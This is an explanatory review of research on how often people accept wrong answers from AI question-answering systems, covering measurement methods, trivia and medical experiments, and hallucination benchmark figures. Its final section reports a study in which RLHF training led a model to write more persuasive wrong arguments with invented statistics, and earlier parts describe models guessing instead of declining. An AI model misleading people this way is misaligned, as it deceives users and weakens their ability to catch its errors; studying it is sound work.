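# How often people accept wrong answers from AI question answering systems, and why it matters most in medicine

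## What counts as accepting a wrong answer, and how it is measured

A question answering system is a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language. Older systems mostly worked in two stages. A retriever picked the most relevant documents from a large collection such as Wikipedia, and then a reader selected a few words from those documents as the answer. *Do Explanations Help Users Detect Errors in Open-Domain QA?* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) tested a system of this type. Newer systems use a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from a vast body of text and writes its answer word by word. Many also search for documents first and cite them in the answer.

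Systems of both types make mistakes, and a language model's mistakes tend to be fluent and plausible. The person who asked has to decide whether to accept the answer, often without knowing enough about the subject to judge it. Accepting a wrong answer is a *false acceptance*. Researchers more often use the term *overreliance*, which means following a system's answer when it is wrong, and contrast it with *underreliance*, which means rejecting a system's answer when it is right. An older term, *automation bias*, refers to the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking. A false acceptance about a film or a football result does little harm, but one in medicine can injure someone, so many of the experiments use medical questions.

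### Four outcomes and two different rates

An answer is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Answer is wrong** | False acceptance (overreliance) | Correct rejection |

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers shown to users that they accept. It is calculated from the bottom row alone and written P(accept | wrong), where the vertical bar means "given that the answer is". González and colleagues report it as "% Accepts | incorrect" and take a high value as a sign that an interface misleads its users. It needs to be read alongside P(accept | right), from the top row, because a person who rejects every answer has a false acceptance rate of zero but gets no use out of the system.

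It is easy to confuse this rate with the share of accepted answers that are wrong, P(wrong | accepted). That share comes from the left-hand column of the table, and it depends on how good the system is as well as on how careful the user is:

P(wrong | accepted) = P(accept | wrong) × P(wrong) ÷ [P(accept | wrong) × P(wrong) + P(accept | right) × P(right)]

Suppose users accept 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers they accept 855 of the 900 right ones and 60 of the 100 wrong ones, so 6.6% of the 915 answers they accept are wrong. If the system is right only half the time, the same users accept 475 right answers and 300 wrong ones, and 38.7% of what they accept is wrong. With a system that is right 99% of the time, the figure drops to about 0.6%. The false acceptance rate is 60% in all three cases, because the users' ability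 to catch errors is the same.

The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends partly on how often the system is wrong. A developer whose system rarely errs can truthfully report that very few of the answers its users accept are wrong, even if those users would accept nearly any error. Many experiments deliberately use a system that is wrong half the time, so the share they find doesn't indicate the share in everyday use. The false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that users accept, is easier to compare between settings, but it can vary for the same person. Someone who sees an error once a month may well check less than someone who sees one every other question.

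A user's overall accuracy, the share of decisions in which the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, can also mislead. With the system that is right 90% of the time, the users in the example correctly accept 855 answers and correctly reject 40, for an accuracy of 89.5%. A person who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. González and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing questions that their system answered correctly exactly half the time, so that accepting every answer would score only 50%.

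### Three ways of observing acceptance

The most direct design shows or reads users a question and the system's answer, then asks them to accept or reject the answer, as González and colleagues did with factual questions that people had typed into Google. Each response falls into one of the four cells, so the false acceptance rate can be calculated by simple counting. The design is somewhat artificial, because hardly anyone presses a "reject" button outside an experiment, and having to choose between two buttons hints that some of the answers are wrong.

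A second design has no button. Participants give their own answer after seeing the system's, and researchers count how often the two agree. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) used this design with yes-or-no medical questions and an invented search engine. The paper points out that agreement does not measure reliance directly, since a participant might have reached the same answer without help. On a yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would agree with the system half the time. Researchers can correct for this by assigning participants to groups at random and comparing the results, particularly with those of a group that never sees the AI. For example, if 45% of people without the system get a question wrong, and 70% of people who have seen the system's wrong answer give that same answer, only 25 percentage points of the 70% can be attributed to the system.

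Agreement also doesn't show how a participant reached an answer. Kim and colleagues let participants use any resources they liked, as people would at home, so some who agreed with the search engine may have looked the matter up first. The researchers therefore recorded clicks on the linked sources and asked participants what they had based their answers on.

The third design asks for an answer twice. The participant first answers unaided, then sees the system's answer, and then either keeps the first answer or changes it. Kim and colleagues decided against this for their own study because they did not expect participants to be able to answer the questions alone. It suits professionals better. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used it with 46 physicians who worked through questions on skin disease. For the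 analysis they took over two ratios from a framework by Schemmer and colleagues:

Relative AI reliance = (cases where the user was first wrong, the system was right, and the user switched to the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the user was first wrong and the system was right)

Relative self-reliance = (cases where the user was first right, the system was wrong, and the user kept the right answer) ÷ (all cases where the user was first right and the system was wrong)

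Ideally both would be 100%. A person who always defers to the system scores 100% on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and a person who ignores the system scores the reverse. Keeping the two measures separate is useful because users' average accuracy can rise even when one measure is low. If a system leads users to correct many wrong first answers and abandon a smaller number of right ones, their average accuracy goes up, but that average doesn't show how many right answers they abandoned.

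Neither ratio covers cases in which the user and the system were both wrong. Relative self-reliance covers only users who first answered correctly, so subtracting it from 100% does not give the false acceptance rate. Chanda and colleagues report 736 decisions by physicians, and their figures imply that the system's answer was wrong in 92 of them. The physician had first answered correctly in 48 of those 92, and only those 48 enter the ratio. In the other 44, the physician was already wrong. If one of these physicians switched to the system's different wrong diagnosis, that would be a false acceptance by any ordinary definition. Relative self-reliance does isolate the harm most clearly attributable to the system, which occurs when a person gives up a right answer for a wrong one.

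People who are asked a question twice also sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to the advice, and Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these changes from those the advice caused. People who have just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from people who turn to the system first. Writing down an answer may make people more attached to it, in which case the experiment would understate how easily they accept wrong answers in ordinary use.

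Researchers have not settled on terms for reliance, which makes results hard to compare across papers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, compares three schemes. When a user starts out wrong, gets correct advice and ends up right, the outcome is called "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. The review finds only limited research on whether these schemes are valid across different domains. It is therefore safer to compare results by what each experiment counted than by the terms used.

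Many studies also ask participants how much they trust the system, usually in a questionnaire at the end. These ratings are easy to collect, but they are a weak substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in that behaviour. They accounted for about 7% of the variation in how often people used the system's explanations to reach a decision.

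A trust questionnaire gives one score for the whole system, but people accept or reject each answer separately. Two people can give the same rating even if one catches most of the errors and the other catches none. Kim and colleagues asked separately about *trust intentions* (whether people wanted to use the system) and *trust beliefs* (what they thought of its ability and integrity), because earlier work had found that a system's expressed confidence can affect the two differently. They used the ratings to complement the behavioural measures, which seems appropriate.

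### How researchers decide which answers are wrong

All of these measures depend on someone knowing the right answer. *Ground truth* is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score the system and the user. If the ground truth is wrong and the system's answer is right, researchers will record a false acceptance when a user sensibly accepts the system's answer.

Studies usually judge whether an answer is wrong by checking it against an answer key. González and colleagues took their questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries for which human annotators had marked the answer in a Wikipedia article. They scored their system by exact match, which can mark a correct answer wrong if it is worded differently. Beforehand, they removed ambiguous questions and those where the system was right but its explanation did not justify the answer. This makes the scoring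 cleaner and the task somewhat tidier than real life. Chanda and colleagues drew most of their 4,855 dermatology questions from two large sets of medical examination questions, 3,412 from MedMCQA and 1,411 from MedQA, and used the answer keys that came with them.

The answer key to a medical examination may be wrong because of a simple mistake, because treatment guidelines have changed since the examiners wrote the question, or because the question omits a detail that would decide between two defensible options. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), Saab, Tu and colleagues had clinicians recheck the MedQA test questions. The clinicians judged 7.4% of them unfit for evaluation because they lacked key information, had incorrect answers or allowed more than one plausible reading.

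A fault rate of that size distorts the results more as systems improve. Suppose a strong system makes 50 real mistakes on 1,000 questions, and on another 30 the system is right but the answer key is wrong. The researchers will count 80 errors. If users accept 60% of truly wrong answers and 95% of right ones, they will accept 30 of the real mistakes and 28 or 29 of the right answers marked wrong. The measured false acceptance rate would be 73%, when the true rate is 60%. With a weak system that makes 500 real mistakes, the same 30 errors in the key would raise the measured rate by only about two points.

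Writing new questions avoids relying on old answer keys but can introduce other defects. Chanda and colleagues built a second set of questions from recently published case reports, which they used to test systems without involving physicians. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each report into a vignette, a short written description of a patient, with the published diagnosis as the reference answer. It then screened the vignettes, answering each one without seeing the reference answer. The screening removed 477 of the 1,538 candidates, nearly a third, including 457 because the text gave the answer away. The same model later graded the systems' answers, so a blind spot in it could have gone undetected through all three steps.

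When there is no answer key, as when judging whether advice was sound, researchers use a panel of experts and often settle disagreements by majority vote. The data then don't distinguish a two-to-one vote from a unanimous one. Experts can also make the same mistake as each other, particularly if they have already seen the system's answer. Chanda and colleagues had three physicians judge, for each of 192 questions, whether the cited sources supported the system's answer. When the majority found support, the answer was still wrong according to the answer key about 7% of the time. Chanda and colleagues note that no source could truly have supported an incorrect answer. These votes were about the citations and did not determine which answers counted as correct, but a panel that did determine this could make the same mistake.

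Researchers can avoid the difficulty by inserting errors on purpose. They show participants a wrong answer to a question whose correct answer is beyond dispute, so they can be confident which answers are wrong and can control how many there are. But invented errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones a system really makes, which would raise or lower the false acceptance rate. González and colleagues kept closer to reality by using mistakes their system had actually made, although they still selected questions so that half of the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues also had their search engine give wrong answers to half of the eight questions, to get enough data on right and wrong answers with and without an expression of doubt.

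When errors are that frequent, attentive participants may grow suspicious, which could make the measured rate lower than it would be for a system they had found dependable. But leaving errors at their natural frequency gives researchers few of them to study. Chanda and colleagues did not raise the frequency of errors, and their figure for relative self-reliance rested on 48 decisions, so its 95% confidence interval was about 27 percentage points wide. A study needs many more participants to have both a realistic error rate and a precise estimate.

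### How often current models guess

Users can only accept wrong answers that a system gives them, so it matters whether a model guesses or declines to answer when it does not know. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, introduced a test of this behaviour called AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a test which rewards right answers but does not penalise wrong ones gives models, and the companies that train them, an incentive to attempt every question. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions with free-form answers, on subjects including health and law, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

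The firm calls its measure of guessing the "hallucination rate", and the definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* needs careful reading:

Hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The hallucination rate covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions to which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part, not the share of all answers that are wrong. In the test's first month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the 40 models compared, 53%, and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. It failed to answer 47% of the questions correctly and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those. This comes to about 41% of all the questions, which is a poor record but less than half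 of what the 88% figure suggests at first sight.

Models released a year later differ greatly on this measure. The two OpenAI figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the other three come from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). "Effort" is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

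| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

A model that answers more questions correctly evidently does not always guess less on the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly, yet it guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this guessing rate was 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The later figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable with the 51%, because Artificial Analysis had revised the test in between and removed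 questions that had become too easy.

The questions are hard by design, so people asking everyday questions will get wrong answers less often than these numbers might suggest. Even so, the guessing rate has a large effect on how many errors reach users. If two models each answer 53 of 100 questions correctly, and one guesses on 88% of the rest, it will give about 41 wrong answers. Users who accept 60% of wrong answers will accept about 25 of them. If the other model guesses on only 11% of the rest, it will give about five wrong answers, and the same users will accept about three.

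## Trivia answers explained by voice or on screen

The 60% acceptance rate in these examples is only an illustration, but González and colleagues measured real rates in 2021. They asked people to accept or reject a system's answers, which tested explanations more directly than some earlier studies had, such as those that asked people to use explanations to predict a system's answers. They wanted to know whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and whether an explanation that works on a screen also works when a voice assistant reads it aloud.

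### The seven conditions

The researchers hired 525 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, and put 75 in each of seven groups. Everyone judged answers to 40 questions from a system they knew as Norby, which was right on half of them. Five groups heard Norby's replies in a synthetic voice, and two read them on a screen.

One question was how many seasons there are of the television series *Marco Polo*. Norby answered "two", and the groups got different amounts of support for it:

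- One group heard the answer alone.
- One group also heard the system's confidence in the answer, which was 41%.
- Two groups, one by voice and one on screen, got the sentence from Wikipedia that contained the answer. It reported that Netflix had cancelled the series after two seasons.
- Two groups, again one by voice and one on screen, got the whole paragraph around that sentence.
- One group heard a one-sentence summary of the paragraph, which was as long as the Wikipedia sentence but held more information.

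Every group that got an explanation also got the confidence figure and the title of the Wikipedia article. The sentence and the paragraph are *extractive explanations*, meaning text copied from a source document. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand because the system could not, so the experiment did not test *generated explanations*, which a language model writes.

A neural network's stated confidence often doesn't match how often it is right. Confidence is *calibrated* when the two match, so that about 40% of the answers given with 40% confidence are correct. To bring the system's confidence figures closer to this, the researchers divided its raw scores for the ten best candidate answers by a single number fitted to data, then turned the results into probabilities. Dividing by a number above one brings the probabilities closer together, which lowers the confidence figures of an overconfident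 system. The ranking of the candidates doesn't change, so the system still gives the same answer. A confidence figure is quick to read or hear, so an explanation is only worth the extra time if it helps people more than the figure does.

Participants received $10 for taking part and a bonus that depended on their decisions:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Gains 15 cents | No change |
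| **Answer is wrong** | Loses 15 cents | No change |

Accepting an answer therefore earned money on average whenever it was more likely to be right than wrong. A person who accepted every answer would have gained and lost equal amounts and earned no bonus. Losses could not reduce the $10, because the researchers treated a negative total as zero. They told participants not to look anything up and monitored whether they left the page. The results therefore describe people who had only their own knowledge and whatever Norby gave them.

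### Accuracy and false acceptance

The table gives people's overall accuracy in each condition. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not try.

| What participants got | By voice | On screen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 57.2% | – |
| Answer and confidence | 68.1% | – |
| Answer, confidence and summary | 71.3% | – |
| Answer, confidence and paragraph | 70.4% | 77.6% |
| Answer, confidence and sentence | 75.6% | 74.7% |

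People who heard only the answer scored little better than the 50% they could have scored by accepting every answer. Giving them the system's confidence raised scores by about 11 points, and a spoken sentence of evidence raised them by another 7.5.

On screen, the paragraph gave the highest accuracy, although its lead over the sentence could easily be chance. Read aloud, it was not detectably better than confidence alone. Unlike readers, listeners can't skip ahead or go back, and they have to remember what they heard. People who heard the paragraph took a median of 45 seconds per question, compared with 16 seconds for those who read it. Over 85% of the readers thought the length was right, compared with 30% of the listeners.

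The researchers had also predicted that the summary would beat the Wikipedia sentence, because it fitted more information into the same length, but it did significantly worse. They suggest that dense speech overloads a listener's memory. This prediction was the fourth of five hypotheses in the published paper. In the preprint, *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020), the fourth hypothesis was that the summary would beat confidence alone. It was ahead by about three points, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both versions describe all five hypotheses as pre-registered, so it is unclear which prediction the researchers actually registered, but the results supported neither.

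The explanations did not help people equally with recognising right answers and catching wrong ones. González and colleagues give the false acceptance rate for four conditions. Because exactly half of the answers were right, the share of right answers that people accepted follows from the other figures:

P(accept | right) = 2 × accuracy − 1 + P(accept | wrong)

| Condition | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
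|---|---|---|
| Confidence alone, by voice | 76% | 40% |
| Sentence, by voice | 85% | 34% |
| Sentence, on screen | 81% | 32% |
| Paragraph, on screen | 85% | 30% |

Every type of explanation led people to accept more of the right answers than confidence alone did, but only the three in the table also led them to accept significantly fewer of the wrong ones. The spoken paragraph and the summary did not significantly reduce acceptance of wrong answers. The spoken sentence helped with both, but it raised acceptance of right answers by nine points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by only six.

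Some of the drop from 40% to 30% with on-screen explanations may come from reading instead of listening. The study had no group that read the answer and the confidence on screen without an explanation, so the researchers compared the on-screen explanations with confidence given by voice. The spoken sentence allows a cleaner comparison, which showed an improvement of six points.

The choice of questions also affected the results, probably in opposite directions. The researchers had removed questions where the evidence did not support a right answer, so in their experiment unsupportive evidence always meant the answer was wrong. It would be a less reliable sign in everyday use, and people who relied on it would reject some right answers. The researchers also removed answers of the wrong kind, such as a place in reply to a question about a date. Almost anyone would have caught those errors,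 so leaving them in would have lowered the false acceptance rates.

### What misled people

A single annotator reviewed the questions on which people had often accepted a wrong answer. Participants were frequently misled on the same 30% of the study's 120 questions. These questions, about 36 in number, must all be among the 60 that the system got wrong. An average false acceptance rate of 30% or 40% therefore includes some errors that fooled many people and others that fooled few.

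In 60 to 65% of the cases, the explanation made the answer seem plausible without confirming it. Asked to name the patron saint of adoptive parents, Norby answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence. The evidence described Anthony as a Portuguese priest and Franciscan friar but did not mention adoption. Few participants are likely to have known that the correct answer is Saint William of Perth, and Anthony, being a saint, was a plausible choice. At 37% confidence, accepting the answer would lose money on average, yet many people accepted it. Text that looks relevant can apparently outweigh a low confidence figure, even when the text doesn't help answer the question.

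In another 30 to 35% of the cases, the question and the evidence shared wording. Norby answered, with 60% confidence, that baseball's National League has 30 teams. According to the evidence, 30 teams play in the National League and the American League, with 15 in each. The start of that sentence closely matched the question, and many people seem to have stopped at the first number. The 60% confidence also favoured accepting the answer, so only someone who read or listened to the end of the sentence could catch the error.

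The preprint includes a third type, prior belief, which accounted for 3 to 5% of errors and does not appear in the published paper. In its example, Norby was asked where the longest bone in the body is found and answered "femur" with 17% confidence. People who knew that the femur is the longest bone tended to accept this, although the question asked for a location. Whether the answer was wrong is debatable, because the evidence explained that the femur is the thigh bone, which told anyone who took it in where the bone is. One person sorted the errors, so all of these shares are best read as rough proportions.

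### Two experiments where explanations helped less

The results were better than many researchers would have expected at the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that explanations added no benefit beyond that of showing the system's confidence. Their participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam that tests logical reasoning. About 100 people took part in each condition. The researchers chose questions on which the system was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT, so that people and system had room to correct each other's mistakes.

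All the assisted groups saw the system's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the system. For the LSAT, it was a one- or two-sentence argument for the recommended answer. On beer reviews, people scored 89% with confidence alone and 88% when they also saw highlights for the recommended verdict, a difference that could easily be chance. The averages were similar because people with an explanation did better when the system was right and worse when it was wrong. A beer review could only be positive or negative, so doing worse on the system's errors meant accepting more of them. The same pattern appeared on the LSAT, where the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong, in the same style.

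Book reviews were an exception. When the system was wrong, people who saw explanations did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these errors were easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the system's obvious mistakes and stopped relying on it. If so, explanations do the most harm when people can't easily spot the error themselves.

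The same researchers tried to fix this by highlighting evidence for both verdicts whenever the system's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. They still had to catch the system's high-confidence errors, for which they saw only evidence supporting the wrong verdict.

*QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) found that explanations slightly helped 354 participants judge answers to questions from the same collection of Google queries that González's team used. Everyone saw the question and a Wikipedia passage with the answer highlighted. One group saw only that, while a second also saw the sentence that justified the answer highlighted. For a third group, the researchers also marked phrases in the question and the passage that supposedly referred to the same thing. If a question asked about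 the White House and the passage described a state capitol, the marking would expose the mismatch.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passage and answer | 90.4% | 55.7% |
| Sentence highlighted as well | 92.4% | 52.9% |
| Matching phrases marked as well | 90.6% | 50.3% |

The marked phrases lowered false acceptance by about five points. The evidence for this effect is reasonably strong, but the evidence that the highlighted sentence had an effect is weaker. Lamm and colleagues told participants that the system was wrong about half the time, but participants still judged roughly 71% of its answers to be correct.

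These rates are far above the 30% that González's team found for a paragraph on screen, although participants in both experiments had a passage to read. The questions probably account for much of the gap, because Lamm's team chose wrong answers that their system was confident about, from passages that did not contain the right answer. They also did not show participants the system's confidence, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the marked phrases would have helped more than a simple percentage.

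### Does new information make the difference?

The González team attributes its better results to retrieved evidence telling people something they did not know, and says so most directly in the preprint. A highlight on a beer review points to words the person can already see, whereas a Wikipedia passage may supply the missing fact. In the published paper, the team puts more weight on a related point, that one good passage can settle a factual question. A single phrase is not enough to settle whether a review is positive, because the writer may praise the smell and then complain about the taste. Lamm's results fit this account fairly well, since all the participants had the passage and the markings only directed their attention within it.

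Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, tested the idea more directly with questions that take two facts to answer, such as which non-Swedish actress starred in a certain film. The system answered Alicia Vikander and showed a paragraph about the film that did not mention she is Swedish. People who saw only such paragraphs accepted 61% of the wrong answers. Adding a second paragraph with the missing fact lowered this to 47%, while acceptance of right answers stayed just under 90%. Highlighting the important sentences made almost no further difference, at 46%. Participants in the González experiment had asked for highlights of this kind, so the explanations people request may not help them reject wrong answers.

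This supports the idea that missing facts matter more than emphasis. However, the experiment was small, with about 24 people in each of four conditions and three wrong answers per person, and the drop from 61% to 47% only just met the researchers' threshold for significance. People still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, even though the second paragraph contained what they needed to catch the error. The added information also made them more confident, and their average confidence in mistaken judgments rose from 3.55 to 3.89 on a five-point scale.

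The González results suggest that novelty isn't the whole explanation. The spoken paragraph contained everything in the spoken sentence and more, but people who heard the paragraph were less accurate than people who heard the sentence. The passage about Saint Anthony was probably new to most participants, and it misled them. The arguments Bansal's team wrote for the LSAT questions were also new text, and they made people worse at catching errors.

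*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a better account, arguing that an explanation helps when a person can use it to check the answer. In its maze example, a person told by a system that a maze has a way out would have to solve the maze to be sure. If the system also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A list of the factors that influenced the system would not let the person check the answer, however faithfully it described the system's reasoning.

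Fok and Weld compared 29 decision tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, including the González experiment, they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer. In all five, people and the system together were, by their count, more accurate than either alone. Only three of the other 24 tasks showed such a gain, and in those three people did just as well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. However, Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known. The González experiment also had no group that worked without the system, so its place among the five is less certain.

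On this account, people could have checked the baseball example but didn't, while the evidence about Saint Anthony could not settle the question. People could reasonably have rejected the Saint Anthony answer for lack of support, but that requires noticing that something is missing, which is harder than noticing a contradiction.

More recent experiments with language models suggest that people use evidence when it is easy to reach but still accept many wrong answers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, each with two source documents they could open on the same screen. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. Overall, participants chose to use 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the right ones. Every group had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many more errors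 people would have accepted without them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked AI-generated answers against a full document, a set of retrieved passages or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People worked faster with the passages than with the full document and did about as well. They were also fast with the model's explanations, but they relied on the AI too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

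## Explanations written by the language model itself

The Wikipedia passages in the González experiment existed before anyone asked a question, so a passage shown with a wrong answer often failed to support it. But a language model writes its explanation to fit its answer. When the answer is wrong, the explanation is usually a fluent argument for it, and the model may invent facts to complete the argument.

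A language model's explanation of its answer gives reasons why the answer should be right. It isn't necessarily a record of how the model arrived at the answer, although people readily take it for one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) began with a small study in which 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. Nine of them took its responses to be a more or less faithful account of how it had worked.

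ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant gave the same wrong answer. All the participants then tried again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed their answer in only three of 47 cases, but became more confident in 19.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

For their main experiment, Kim and colleagues recruited 308 American adults online in August 2024. Each person answered eight of 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they chose ones that fewer than half of a pilot group had got right.

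For each question, participants saw one response from "Theta", an invented AI assistant that was right half the time. The response was an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. To get the explanations, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. It produced an argument in both cases. Participants could click the links but were told not to search elsewhere, and they never learned whether Theta had been right.

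| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Most of the pilot group had answered these questions incorrectly without help, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates. An explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and agreement with wrong ones by about five. Average accuracy therefore rose slightly, from 44.5% to 47.7%, even though people accepted more wrong answers.

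Participants apparently couldn't tell a good explanation from a bad one. On a seven-point scale, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also made participants more confident and reduced the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%. That drop matters because asking a follow-up question is one way to discover an error.

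Sources alone had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers by six points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by ten. Adding an explanation undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers. The better format depends partly on how accurate the system is. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would answer about 74% of questions correctly with an explanation and sources and about 69% with sources alone, but they would still accept more of its errors with the explanation.

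The sources helped even though people seldom opened them. Participants clicked on a link in about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never clicked. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37% of the time if they clicked and 24% of the time if they had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may arise because more careful participants chose to click. Even those who clicked accepted 63% of the wrong answers. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but poor or invented ones could well do harm, because several participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible.

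Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered "yes", then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by accident and in only three questions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. It is more striking that so many people accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted, when the text had fewer than 180 words and needed no special knowledge.

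### Generated explanations compared with retrieved passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that compared generated explanations directly with the material a search engine would find. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged whether 20 claims were true or false. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection that people had written to fool one another. The first group saw only the claim, and the second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia. The third saw the claim with a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had written from the same paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation, and the fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments, one for the claim and one against.

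ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows people's accuracy separately for the claims ChatGPT got right and the claims it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
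| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Each claim was either true or false, so 35% accuracy means that when the verdict was wrong, people followed it 65% of the time. They would have done better with no help. This problem wasn't visible in the overall averages, which were nearly the same with the explanation (74%) and with the paragraphs (73%). People also needed only about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs, which made the explanation seem more efficient.

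When people who had only the explanation did catch an error, it was most often because ChatGPT had contradicted itself. For example, one true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled it false, but its explanation stated that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the 2025 experiment with a newer model also found that explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers and that contradictions lower it.

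### Training on human approval

Contradictions can warn people only if the model keeps producing them, and a common training method may train it to avoid them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. This process favours answers that look right to the raters, whether or not they are right.

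*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes errors harder to catch. A small model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, answered reading-comprehension questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, it chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Then 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, received the passage and the model's argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct.

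The model was trained in two ways, each using a different reward model. One reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one.

| Reward model | False acceptance before training | False acceptance after training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
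| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |

These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed. The model's accuracy improved little, if at all. The evaluators hadn't become lazier either, since they used the full three minutes in both cases.

Wen and colleagues also compared the model's arguments before and after training. Before training, the model often contradicted itself, for example by defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics about the economics of academic publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

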